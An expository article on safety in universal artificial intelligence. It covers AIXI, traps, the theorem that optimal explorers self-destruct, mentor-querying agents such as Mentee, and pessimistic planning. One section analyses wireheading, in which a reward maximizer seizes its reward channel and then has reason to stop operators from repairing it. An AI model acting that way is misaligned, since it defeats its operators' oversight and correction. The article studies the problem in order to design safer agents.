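# Pessimistic and mentor-querying agents in universal artificial intelligence

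## Bayesian agents that consider every computable world

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and act in a world it knows almost nothing about in advance. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter began developing it around 2000. Its central object is AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable world possible, gives simpler worlds more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and researchers use it as a limiting case. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but say that nobody has yet derived practical algorithms that scale from it.

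The theory is useful for studying safety because limited computing power cannot explain such an agent's failures. Michael Cohen, Hutter and several co-authors have designed a family of safer variants. Like AIXI, these agents consider a vast class of worlds, but they treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous and let a trusted mentor choose the action when their own grounds for acting are too weak. Two failures of plain reward maximization motivate these designs, and stating either one precisely requires some notation.

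### Histories, policies and world-models

At each time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the world returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of all actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each action after each history. A world-model $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ of each observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. The true world, $\mu$, has the same form.

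Because a world-model takes the whole history as its input, it can describe worlds in which no situation ever repeats. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give the example of a world that gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and that word correctly describes the number of the current step. The agent has to classify a new number at every step, but a short program can describe the whole world.

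The agent cares about all its future rewards, but about distant ones less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the value of a policy $\pi$ in a world-model $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$ is

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\,\Big|\,h_{<t}\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ scales the sum to the range of a single reward, so a steady reward of 1/2 has value 1/2, and a value of 1 means the maximum reward at every step forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 44 steps carry 99% of the weight, so later rewards hardly matter to the agent. Such a span is called the effective horizon. Value always counts rewards from the present history onwards, however the agent reached it.

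The agent does not know $\mu$. It starts with a countable list of world-models and a prior weight $w(\nu) > 0$ for each. After every step it multiplies each weight by the probability which that world-model gave to the observation and reward that actually arrived, and then rescales so that the weights add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \propto w(\nu)\prod_{k<t}\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

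Suppose an agent has one lever to pull and two world-models. In the first, the lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0; in the second, the probability is 1/3. The prior weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The agent pulls the lever and gets 0. Multiplying each prior weight by the probability of that result gives 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.267 and 0.2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.133, which rescale to posterior weights of 2/3 and 1/3. A second failure makes the weights equal, and a third puts the more pessimistic second model ahead, 2/3 to 1/3. The agent treats only the world's responses as evidence, not its own actions.

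To make a forecast, the agent averages the forecasts of all its world-models by their current weights. The result is the mixture, $\xi$. After the second failure it gives the next pull a 1/2 chance of paying. Values average in the same way:

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t}) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

All values lie between 0 and 1, so a world-model with a weight of 0.01 can lower the average by at most about 0.01, even if it predicts ruin. An agent that maximizes the average will therefore accept a small chance of ruin for a modest gain.

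### The universal prior and AIXI

Hutter's list of world-models includes every computable one, meaning every one whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired precision. There are infinitely many, but each has a finite program, so the list is countable. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives each world-model $\nu$ a prior weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a world-model that needs ten more bits gets 1/1024 as much. This universal prior goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, and it formalizes Occam's razor by favoring world-models with shorter programs.

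*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture $\xi$, which means that after each history AIXI acts to maximize $V_\xi^\pi$. The definition contains no separate instruction to explore. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI tries something unfamiliar when it expects the knowledge gained to lead to enough later reward, and it stops once it is sufficiently certain.

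It is just as important that the definition omits three assumptions made in much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards: that the latest observation contains everything relevant, that the world has finitely many states, and that the agent can recover from any mistake (ergodicity). Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, makes none of these assumptions, and gives a good reason for this by contrasting a video game with a robot. An agent that loses a video game can play the same game again, so it has little reason to be careful. A robot that drives off a cliff may be destroyed and so learn nothing from the mistake.

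Bayesian learning works surprisingly well without these assumptions. Leike shows that if the true world has positive prior weight, the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it is following converges to the true value with probability 1. But the agent can remain wrong forever about courses of action it never takes, and it can correct those errors only by trying them.

### Two doors

An agent can make some choices only once, as in Hutter's "HeavenHell" example, which can be pictured as a choice between two doors. Behind one door the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and behind the other it receives 0 forever. Once it goes through either door, it cannot leave. The good door is on the left in one possible world and on the right in the other, and the agent has no way to find out which world it is in before it chooses.

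An agent that knew which world it was in would choose the good door and get a value of 1. For an agent that doesn't know, each door is catastrophic in one of the two worlds. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected value of 1/2 in both. Learning doesn't help either, because the first reward reveals which world the agent is in only after it has chosen a door. The room behind the bad door is a trap, a situation from which the agent can never recover its earlier prospects.

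Traps rule out one natural performance guarantee, that an agent's average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Regret is the difference between the reward the best policy would have collected from the start and the reward the agent collected. A good learner can meet this guarantee in recoverable worlds, but no agent can meet it in every computable world, because a single wrong choice can reduce its reward by a fixed amount at every later step.

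### Becoming optimal in the long run

A guarantee that covers every computable world therefore has to forgive the choice of door. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed one that does. Write $V_\nu^*(h_{<t})$ for the highest value that any policy can achieve from the history $h_{<t}$ onwards. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world $\nu$ of the class,

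$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

with probability 1 where worlds or policies involve chance. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero on average over time, which permits serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough.

Both versions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position. Lattimore and Hutter themselves remarked that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no policy does better there. By this standard, every policy in the two-door example is optimal after the first step.

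AIXI fails even this lenient standard, as Laurent Orseau proved in 2010, because it can stop exploring too soon. Cohen and colleagues work through a small example with a discount factor of 0.9. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action either never gives a reward, or gives none until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a prior weight of 1/2 to "never" and 1/4 to "from the beginning", and spreads the rest over later steps. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for leaving it alone, so a Bayesian agent will experiment early. But after a failed attempt at step 100, the weight on "never" is 102/103, and another attempt has an expected value of at most about 0.455. The agent therefore keeps to the safe action, and will not find out if the second action starts giving rewards at step 5,000.

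Agents that explore more do meet the standard. Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws one world-model at random according to the posterior weights and acts for a while as if it were true, is weakly asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced Inq, an agent that explores more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, provided that its effective horizon stays bounded. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's earlier proof that no policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable worlds, because that proof covers only policies that never randomize.

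### Why the optimal explorer comes to grief

The answer of Cohen and colleagues is that they end up destroyed or incapacitated, with probability 1. The theorem needs one condition on the true world, the No Heaven Assumption:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

In words, the agent cannot receive near-maximal reward forever. It may still receive single rewards of 1, even infinitely often, as long as they do not fill its whole effective horizon.

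An event $E$ is accessible infinitely often if some recognizable kind of situation keeps recurring, and some computable course of action, a fixed number of steps long, would cause $E$ from there with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$ each time. By the theorem, under the No Heaven Assumption, every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent.

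The proof turns on a lemma with the name "Try Everything". Take a course of action and a recurring situation, and suppose the agent follows the course from that situation only five times in its entire existence. Now consider a different world, which matches the true one exactly until the sixth attempt and pays the maximum reward forever after it. A program can compute this world if one can compute the true one, so it belongs to the class that the guarantee covers. The agent never makes a sixth attempt, so its history looks exactly the same in both worlds. In the second world, though, a value of 1 is there for the taking at every new opportunity, while the agent's actual value stays below 1 by the No Heaven Assumption. The gap between the two never closes. That contradicts the guarantee, and so the agent must make the sixth attempt, and the seventh, and so on without end. (The published proof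 handles single actions first and extends the result to longer courses by induction.)

If each separate attempt brings about $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance that $E$ has still not happened after $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 37% after a hundred attempts and 0.004% after a thousand. If $E$ is the agent's own destruction, an agent that keeps making these attempts will almost certainly destroy itself, which is the result the paper's title refers to.

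The argument holds however far-fetched the hypothesis of sudden bliss is. The imagined world only has to be in the class, even if its prior weight is $2^{-1000000}$. One author had a question of this kind in childhood: could he fly if he only jumped from high enough up? It seemed unlikely to him, but it bothered him that he could never find out. An agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal has to settle such questions.

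How much one should conclude from this depends largely on the word "incapacitated", which means that recognizable opportunities for self-destruction no longer keep turning up. Cohen and colleagues defend the word by arguing that an advanced agent in the real world that has lost all such opportunities has also lost most of its ordinary powers, but they concede that it would be an odd description of a chess program. The theorem also gives no time limit, so the disaster might lie far beyond any realistic period of use. For weakly optimal agents the conclusion is slightly weaker: $E$ happens or stops being accessible in situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

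Relaxing the No Heaven Assumption does not help the known designs, since Thompson sampling, Inq and a third agent, BayesExp, try everything whether or not a heaven exists. The way to avoid the problem is to give up the optimality guarantee. AIXI lacks that guarantee, so the theorem does not apply to it, and how it fares in a world with traps depends on its prior. The paper describes AIXI's refusal to explore further as reasonable in light of the theorem. Anyone who wants a provable guarantee of good performance has to aim for something weaker than optimality.

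### When the agent learns too well

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a second problem, which arises even if an agent learns a nearly perfect policy without coming to harm. The policy maximizes a formal quantity that the designers could only roughly match to what they wanted.

In Hutter's scheme, the humans are part of the agent's world, and they use the reward to dictate what is good and bad. But $r_t$ is whatever number arrives at the agent's input. An operator's judgment reaches that input through a keyboard, cables and a computer, and an agent that can control any of these can supply the number itself. Researchers call this wireheading. Leike explains that the name comes from an experiment James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats could stimulate the reward centre of their own brains by pushing a button.

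Suppose an agent can earn an average reward of 0.7 through honest work, or it can try to seize its reward channel. Seizing the channel yields a reward of 1 forever if it succeeds, and 0 forever if the operators notice and switch the agent off. If the plan succeeds with probability $p$, its value is $p$, so a reward maximizer prefers it to honest work whenever $p$ exceeds 0.7. The formula for value doesn't include what the operators intended. After seizing the channel, the agent also has an incentive to stop anyone who might repair it, since a repair would threaten its future reward.

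Unlike the theorem about exploration, this argument depends on three premises: a route to the reward channel exists, the agent is able to take it, and the agent's world-models correctly predict the payoff. An agent confined to a board game meets none of these conditions. Where they do hold, better learning makes the problem worse. An agent falls into traps because it does not know the world, and experience would correct that if the agent survived. But an agent that knew $\mu$ exactly would see the value of seizing the channel even more clearly.

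### The mentor, and what the guarantees assume

The two dangers have different causes, but walking through an untested door and taking over one's own reward channel are both new events in the agent's history. Ebtekar and Cohen treat novelty as a sign of both kinds of danger. Like the earlier papers, they have the agent leave novel steps to a mentor, which is a human or a policy already known to be safe. The mentor chooses the action whenever the agent hands over control. The agent learns from what follows, so it benefits from exploration without choosing the experiments.

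The mentor does not have to be good at the task, which is why Cohen and colleagues avoid the word "expert". Their mentor-guided agent, Mentee, is guaranteed to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run, whatever the mentor's level. But the mentor must be someone who can be trusted to avoid the particular disaster at stake, so a flying task needs a pilot and a surgical task needs a surgeon.

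Instead of acting as a mentor, a human can oversee the agent and block catastrophic actions. The overseer must recognize every dangerous action in time, whereas a mentor only has to know one safe thing to do. Where people can spot the risks as they arise, Cohen and colleagues think the veto is better because it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. But they worry that in complex worlds, a mentor may avoid a lethal sequence of actions merely because it is intricate and unfamiliar, and would not see the danger if an agent proposed it.

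The guarantees for mentor-guided agents, like most results about Bayesian learners, assume prior support, which means that the true world has positive prior weight, $w(\mu) > 0$. If the agent also has to predict its mentor, the mentor's true policy must have positive prior weight among the policies the agent considers. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call this condition by its older name, a "grain of truth".

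Any positive prior weight $w(\mu)$ on the true world $\mu$ is enough for accurate prediction, because the mixture $\xi$ is a weighted sum that includes $\mu$. Whatever sequence of observations and rewards arrives, $\xi$ gives it at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ does. If the weight is one in a thousand, the mixture's probability is never less than a thousandth of the true one, however long the sequence. If the mixture kept making sizeable prediction errors, this ratio would fall toward zero, so the errors have to die out. The performance bound of Ebtekar and Cohen also loosens only logarithmically as the weight shrinks. The weight enters as $\ln(1/w(\mu))$, which under the universal prior is proportional to the length of the true world's shortest program.

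With the universal prior, assuming that the true world has positive prior probability amounts to assuming that the world is computable. Leike considers this a rather weak assumption because current physical theories are computable and a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. The assumption is harder to satisfy when the world contains other agents as powerful as AIXI, which are incomputable. Even when it holds, a badly chosen prior can mislead an agent. For a human mentor, the corresponding assumption is that one of the policies on the agent's list gives the right probability for everything the human might do, after any history.

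## Asking the mentor when there is much to learn

An agent with a mentor needs a rule for when to ask. If it always asked, it would never do better than the mentor, who would have to do all the work. If it stopped asking too early, it might never find out that the mentor knows a better way to act. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed the earliest rule in this line of work, which makes the agent more likely to hand over control the more it expects to learn from watching the mentor act. The rule is for a boxed agent that acts in episodes of $m$ steps and hands over whole episodes at a time.

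The measure of learning comes from Inq, which Cohen and colleagues designed to seek the course of action that would teach it the most. With a mentor, the agent only estimates how informative the mentor's next actions would be, instead of looking for the most informative actions itself. Michael Cohen gave the motive for this change in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it."

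### Beliefs about the world and about the mentor

The agent starts with two lists. One contains the world-models $\nu$ with their prior weights $w(\nu)$, as before. The other contains policies $\pi$ that the mentor might be following, with prior weights $w(\pi)$. Bayes' rule updates both lists, but the second changes only when the mentor acts:

$$w(\pi\mid h_{<t})\propto w(\pi)\prod_{k<t,\ \text{mentor acted at }k}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k}).$$

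The weight of a pair, one world-model together with one mentor policy, is the product of the two separate weights.

With these pairs the agent can forecast how an episode would go if the mentor ran it. It can also calculate what its weights would be after each imagined episode. The expected information gain is how far the weights would move, averaged over all imagined episodes according to their probability.

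"Distance" here means the KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. For each hypothesis, take the logarithm of its new weight divided by its old weight, and then average these logarithms in proportion to the new weights. If the old weights are $w_j$ and the new ones $w'_j$, the divergence in bits is

$$\sum_j w'_j\log_2\frac{w'_j}{w_j}.$$

It is zero if no weight has changed and positive otherwise.

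The lever from the earlier example makes a convenient test case, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on payout chances of 2/3 and 1/3. Since pulling the lever is the only possible action, the mentor's choice reveals nothing about the mentor, and all the information concerns the world. A failure moves the weights to 2/3 and 1/3, which is a gain of

$$\tfrac23\log_2\frac{2/3}{0.8}+\tfrac13\log_2\frac{1/3}{0.2}\approx -0.175+0.246\approx 0.070\text{ bits.}$$

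A success moves them to 8/9 and 1/9, for a gain of about 0.041 bits. The agent assigns probability 0.4 to a failure and 0.6 to a success, so its expected gain is 0.4 × 0.070 + 0.6 × 0.041 ≈ 0.053 bits.

Watching the mentor can yield much more information than this. If the agent gave equal weight to a mentor who always turns left and one who always turns right, seeing a single turn would show which mentor it had and yield exactly 1 bit. Information gains about the world and about the mentor add up, because the weight of each pair of world model and mentor model is the product of their individual weights.

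The query probability for episode $i$ is then

$$p_i=\min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i\},$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the expected information gain from letting the mentor run that episode and $\eta>0$ is a constant that the designer chooses. With $\eta=10$, the agent at the lever hands over with probability 0.53. Once its weights have reached 0.99 and 0.01, the expected gain is down to about 0.0033 bits and the query probability to 0.033.

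The rule distinguishes ignorance from chance. An agent that is sure it faces a fair coin cannot predict the next toss, but no toss would change its weights, so it has no reason to ask. But the rule counts all information alike, so if two corridors are equally good, the agent still has a reason to ask which one the mentor prefers.

### A finite supply of uncertainty

The query probability shrinks because the agent has only so much to learn. The amount is the entropy of its prior,

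$$\mathrm{Ent}(w)=\sum_j w_j\log_2\frac{1}{w_j},$$

where $j$ now runs over all pairs of a world-model and a mentor policy. For the two lever models, the entropy is 0.72 bits. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}p_i^2\ \le\ \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)},$$

where $\pi^h$ is the mentor's true policy (the $h$ stands for "human") and $\mu$ is the true world. The proof takes four steps.

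It begins with a single episode. By definition $p_i$ is at most $\eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i$, and multiplying both sides by $p_i$ gives $p_i^2\le\eta\,p_i\,\mathrm{IG}_i$.

With probability $p_i$ the mentor runs the episode, and the agent then expects to gain $\mathrm{IG}_i$. Otherwise the agent acts for itself, and its information gain cannot be negative because it is a KL divergence. So the agent's expected gain from the episode, taken over both cases, is at least $p_i\,\mathrm{IG}_i$.

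The third step adds up these total gains over the first $N$ episodes. Write $w_j(i)$ for the weight of pair $j$ just before episode $i$. Drawing a history from the agent's overall forecast and then a pair from the posterior amounts to the same thing as drawing a pair from the prior and then a history from that pair. The expected sum of the gains is therefore

$$\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}_j\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\log_2\frac{w_j(i+1)}{w_j(i)}=\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}_j\log_2\frac{w_j(N)}{w_j}\ \le\ \sum_j w_j\log_2\frac1{w_j}=\mathrm{Ent}(w),$$

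where $\mathbb{E}_j$ is the expectation if pair $j$ is the true one. The first equality holds because the sum telescopes: the numerator of each term cancels against the denominator of the next. The inequality holds because no weight can exceed 1. Together, the three steps show that the agent itself expects the sum of the $p_i^2$ to be at most $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$.

The last step is to bound the true expectation using the agent's expectation. The agent's expectation is a weighted average over all pairs, in which the true pair has weight $w(\pi^h)w(\mu)$. Every term in the average is non-negative, so the true expectation times this weight is at most the agent's expectation. Dividing both sides by the weight gives the theorem.

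In the lever example, with $\eta=10$, the bound is about 9 if the more heavily weighted model is true and about 36 if the other one is. A poor prior raises the bound most through this last division. Under a universal prior, the weight of the truth can be extremely small. The agent cannot calculate the bound because it doesn't know which pair is true.

The theorem bounds the sum of the squares of the probabilities $p_i$, so $p_i$ goes to zero with probability 1. But the probabilities themselves can add up to infinity.

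The proof needs a prior that supports both the world and the mentor and has finite entropy. The plain universal prior, with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, has infinite entropy. Cohen and colleagues had already solved this problem for Inq by using weights proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$ for some small $\varepsilon>0$, which favor short programs slightly more strongly.

### Why the agent's reward catches up with the mentor's

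An agent that asks less and less would be of little use if it stopped in ignorance. The second main theorem rules this out:

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\Big(V_\mu^{\text{agent}}(h_{<i})-V_\mu^{\pi^h}(h_{<i})\Big)\ge 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Here $h_{<i}$ is the history before episode $i$, and value means the expected reward within that episode. For any positive margin, the agent's value falls below the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

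The proof relies on the fact that, with probability 1, the true pair's weight stays above some positive number $z$ forever. Suppose the first lever model is true and has weight 0.8, so the reciprocal of its weight is 1.25. After a success, which has a true probability of 2/3, the reciprocal is 9/8; after a failure it is 3/2. The average is 2/3 × 9/8 + 1/3 × 3/2 = 1.25, the same as before. In general, the expected reciprocal of the true pair's weight never increases. A convergence theorem for such processes (supermartingales) then implies that the reciprocal converges to a finite value with probability 1, so the weight cannot approach zero.

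This gives the agent accurate predictions about the mentor's policy. When it acts for itself, the boxed agent plans with its single most probable world-model. Suppose that this model and the true world differ by at least $\varepsilon$ in the probability they give to some particular episode under the mentor's control. The most probable model has at least as much weight as the true one, so both have at least $z$, and one of them gives the episode a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. The agent's own forecast therefore gives it at least $z\varepsilon$. If the episode happened, it would change the ratio of the two models' weights by a factor of at least $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, so the agent has something to learn. Cohen and colleagues work out how much, in natural units:

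$$\mathrm{IG}_i\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,z^3\,\varepsilon\,\big(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\big)^2.$$

If errors of size $\varepsilon$ kept recurring, the query probability would keep returning to some fixed positive level, which contradicts the first theorem, so such errors eventually stop. However, the expected gain that the formula guarantees for a given error can be very small. With $z=0.5$ and an error of ten percentage points, it is only about 0.000024 bits. The agent also does not know $z$, so it cannot use a low expected gain to bound its error.

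A Bayesian learner gets better at predicting what it actually experiences. As the query probability goes to zero, nearly all of the agent's experience comes from following its own plan, so its predictions about that plan become accurate.

The agent picks the plan it rates highest using its world-model, so it rates that plan at least as highly as the mentor's policy. Suppose the mentor would really earn 0.6 and the agent's plan only 0.5. Then the agent must be either overrating its own plan or underrating the mentor's policy by at least 0.05. Both kinds of error eventually stop, so the shortfall does too.

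The theorem gives a lower bound on the agent's performance but no upper bound. Cohen and colleagues speculate that the boxed agent would become vastly better than any human, since nobody learns everything they could from their observations. They suggest that if an operator gave it enough data about cancer, it could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor was no good at the subject. They also point out that many copies of the agent could share one mentor, and that the operators could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied, though they would then lose any guarantee of further improvement.

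But this lower bound on performance can fall because the theorem, like asymptotic optimality, doesn't penalize past mistakes. An agent that has ruined its own prospects only has to do as well as a mentor who takes over from that point.

### Mentee, which asks step by step

The boxed agent aims to maximize reward only within the current episode, so a mentor who runs the whole episode shows it everything relevant to that goal. Mentee, the agent introduced alongside the proof that optimal explorers end up destroyed or incapacitated, has no episodes and aims to maximize reward over its whole future. A single step by the mentor may teach it almost nothing, because what it needs to observe may happen twenty steps later.

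Mentee therefore considers stretches of mentor control of every length $m$, including stretches that could have begun up to $m-1$ steps ago. Its query probability at step $t$ is

$$p_t=\sum_{m\ge1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,\mathrm{IG}_{m,k}\Big\},$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_{m,k}$ is the gain that the agent expected, $k$ steps ago, from the next $m$ steps under the mentor. The fractions in front ensure that the total never exceeds 1. One-step stretches can contribute at most 1/2 to it, two-step stretches 1/6 and three-step stretches 1/12.

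The agent decides afresh at every step instead of committing to a whole stretch. Inq does the same because, as Cohen and colleagues explain, an agent that kept committing to long expeditions would have its value plummet repeatedly. Finishing a stretch therefore takes many separate decisions. If a stretch of length $m$ contributes $\rho$ to the query probability at each of its steps, the proof guarantees that the agent finishes it with probability at least $\rho^m$, and it bounds the sum of $\rho^{m+1}$. For one-step stretches, this is the sum of squares again. For ten-step stretches, $\rho$ is at most 1/1100, so $\rho^m$ is below $10^{-30}$. The bound is enough to prove a statement about the limit, but it is too weak to predict how long an agent will take to learn.

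If its effective horizon stays bounded, Mentee has the same two guarantees in the limit as the boxed agent, but for all its future rewards. When it acts for itself, it maximizes expected reward under the full mixture $\xi$ rather than the most probable model. Ebtekar and Cohen later dropped the calculation of information gain and had mentors take over at random times on a preset schedule. This let them prove rates of convergence.

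### A grid with traps

In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) lists the experiment with Mentee as his main contribution to the joint work. That experiment builds on an earlier one in which Inq had to find a dispenser in a square grid without traps. The dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent entered its cell. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp beat Thompson sampling, probably because a Thompson sampler moves at random whenever its sampled hypothesis places the dispenser beyond its planning range. Cohen and colleagues remark that exploring such a grid well only requires visiting new cells.

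The new experiment made exploration dangerous by placing traps on a 10 × 10 grid with walls and dispensers. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start, so an agent had to enter unexplored cells to reach one. An agent that entered ten new cells blindly would have about an 11% chance of avoiding every trap.

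The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random, so it was safe but weak. Mentee did not know this policy. It considered every policy that, in each cell, picks uniformly from some non-empty set of the four directions. There are $15^{100}$ such policies, but the agent could keep separate beliefs for each cell. All the agents began with equal prior probabilities for the four things a cell might contain: nothing, a wall, a dispenser or a trap.

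Because the agents could not plan exactly, they looked six steps ahead and estimated the value of their options from 1,200 simulated futures. The discount factor was 0.99. The constant $\eta$ was 0.1, which made Mentee certain to ask whenever it expected to gain at least 10 bits. Catt and his co-authors also tried values of $\eta$ from 0.01 to 10,000. They averaged the main results over 20 runs from one random seed, and other seeds gave similar results.

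Mentee collected more reward than its mentor, and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. Those three agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). Its query probability fell slowly, so the mentor kept leading it away from dispensers it had already found, and its approximate planner was slow to find the way back.

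Mentee beat the three explorers partly because only it had help from someone who knew where the traps were. Its lead over the mentor is more interesting, because Mentee learned where to stay by watching the mentor wander past the dispensers. Catt's abstract makes a stronger claim, describing Mentee as an agent that learns to outperform its mentor. Mentee did so in the grid, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will do so elsewhere.

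The grid's setup also made it hard to see a danger that the query rule does not address. Every agent initially believed that an unvisited cell had a one-in-four chance of being a trap. Because a trap meant a reward of −30 forever and the alternative was an occasional 1, plain reward maximization already gave Mentee good reason to stay on cells that the mentor had crossed. An agent whose prior gave traps very little weight would not have this reason, because the possibility of a trap would barely change the expected reward it maximizes. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but when Mentee acts for itself, it can still walk into a trap while following what it believes to be the best plan.

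## How the pessimistic agent plans and when it defers

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) changed how an agent plans to keep its plans from leading it into a trap. Their agent judges each plan by how it would turn out in the worst of the worlds it considers plausible. Like Mentee, it has no episodes and decides at every step whether to act or hand over control.

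### Planning for the worst plausible world

At each step the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight. It takes models from the top of the ranking until their weights add up to more than β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the agent's pessimism level. These models form the plausible set. If $\nu^1,\nu^2,\dots$ are the models in order of weight, the set is

$$\mathcal M_t^\beta=\{\nu^1,\dots,\nu^k\},\qquad k=\min\Big\{n:\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}w(\nu^j\mid h_{<t})>\beta\Big\}.$$

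The plausible set is always finite, even if the agent started with infinitely many models, because the weights add up to 1 and β is less than 1. The worst-case value of a policy is its lowest value in any model of the set, and the agent plans to follow the policy for which this is highest:

$$\pi_t^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^\beta}V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

The agent takes only the first action of this plan. At the next step it updates the weights, forms a new plausible set and plans again.

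Suppose three world-models have the weights below, and many others share the remaining 0.02. The agent must choose between a familiar action and a novel one.

| World-model | Weight | Value of the novel action | Value of the familiar action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Harmless B | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Ruinous | 0.08 | 0 | 0.7 |

The novel action's expected value is at least 0.81 and the familiar action's is at most about 0.71, so an agent that maximizes expected reward takes the novel action. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 does the same. Its plausible set contains only the two harmless models, because their combined weight of 0.90 exceeds β, and the novel action is better in both. With β = 0.95, the set must also include the ruinous model, which lowers the novel action's worst-case value to 0. The familiar action's worst-case value is still 0.7, so the agent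 takes that action instead.

Once a model is in the plausible set, its weight no longer matters. With these payoffs, an agent that maximizes expected reward would accept up to a 22% chance of ruin. The pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 refuses the novel action whenever a single model that predicts ruin has a weight of at least 5%, because the models outside its plausible set have a combined weight of less than 5%. Models with less weight can also be in the set, depending on how the remaining weight is distributed.

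If β is below 0.60, the plausible set in the example contains only Harmless A, and the agent plans as if that model were true, just as the boxed agent does. In a 2020 forum post of the same title, Michael Cohen describes the agent at zero pessimism as similar to AIXI. They differ in that AIXI averages over all its world-models.

The formula picks one worst world for a whole plan. Take a plan that pays 1 today and 0 tomorrow in one plausible world, and 0 today and 1 tomorrow in another. Leaving discounting aside, the plan averages 1/2 in both worlds, so its worst-case value is 1/2. Cohen and Hutter also give an algorithm for approximating the agent, but the algorithm takes a new minimum at every step. It would combine the bad day of one world with the bad day of the other and value the plan at 0. An agent that ran this algorithm could be more pessimistic than the one in the theorems. (Either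 calculation is far too expensive for a realistic range of worlds.)

Earlier work on planning for the worst case mostly dealt with worlds that have finitely many states. Matthias Heger proposed maximizing the worst possible return in 1994, but Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Later methods consider only errors within some tolerance. Cohen and Hutter object that these methods assume the agent knows the probabilities about equally well everywhere, which requires it to have observed every failure it is supposed to avoid. The pessimistic agent's set of plausible world-models can include one that predicts a disaster that has never happened, as long as that model has enough weight.

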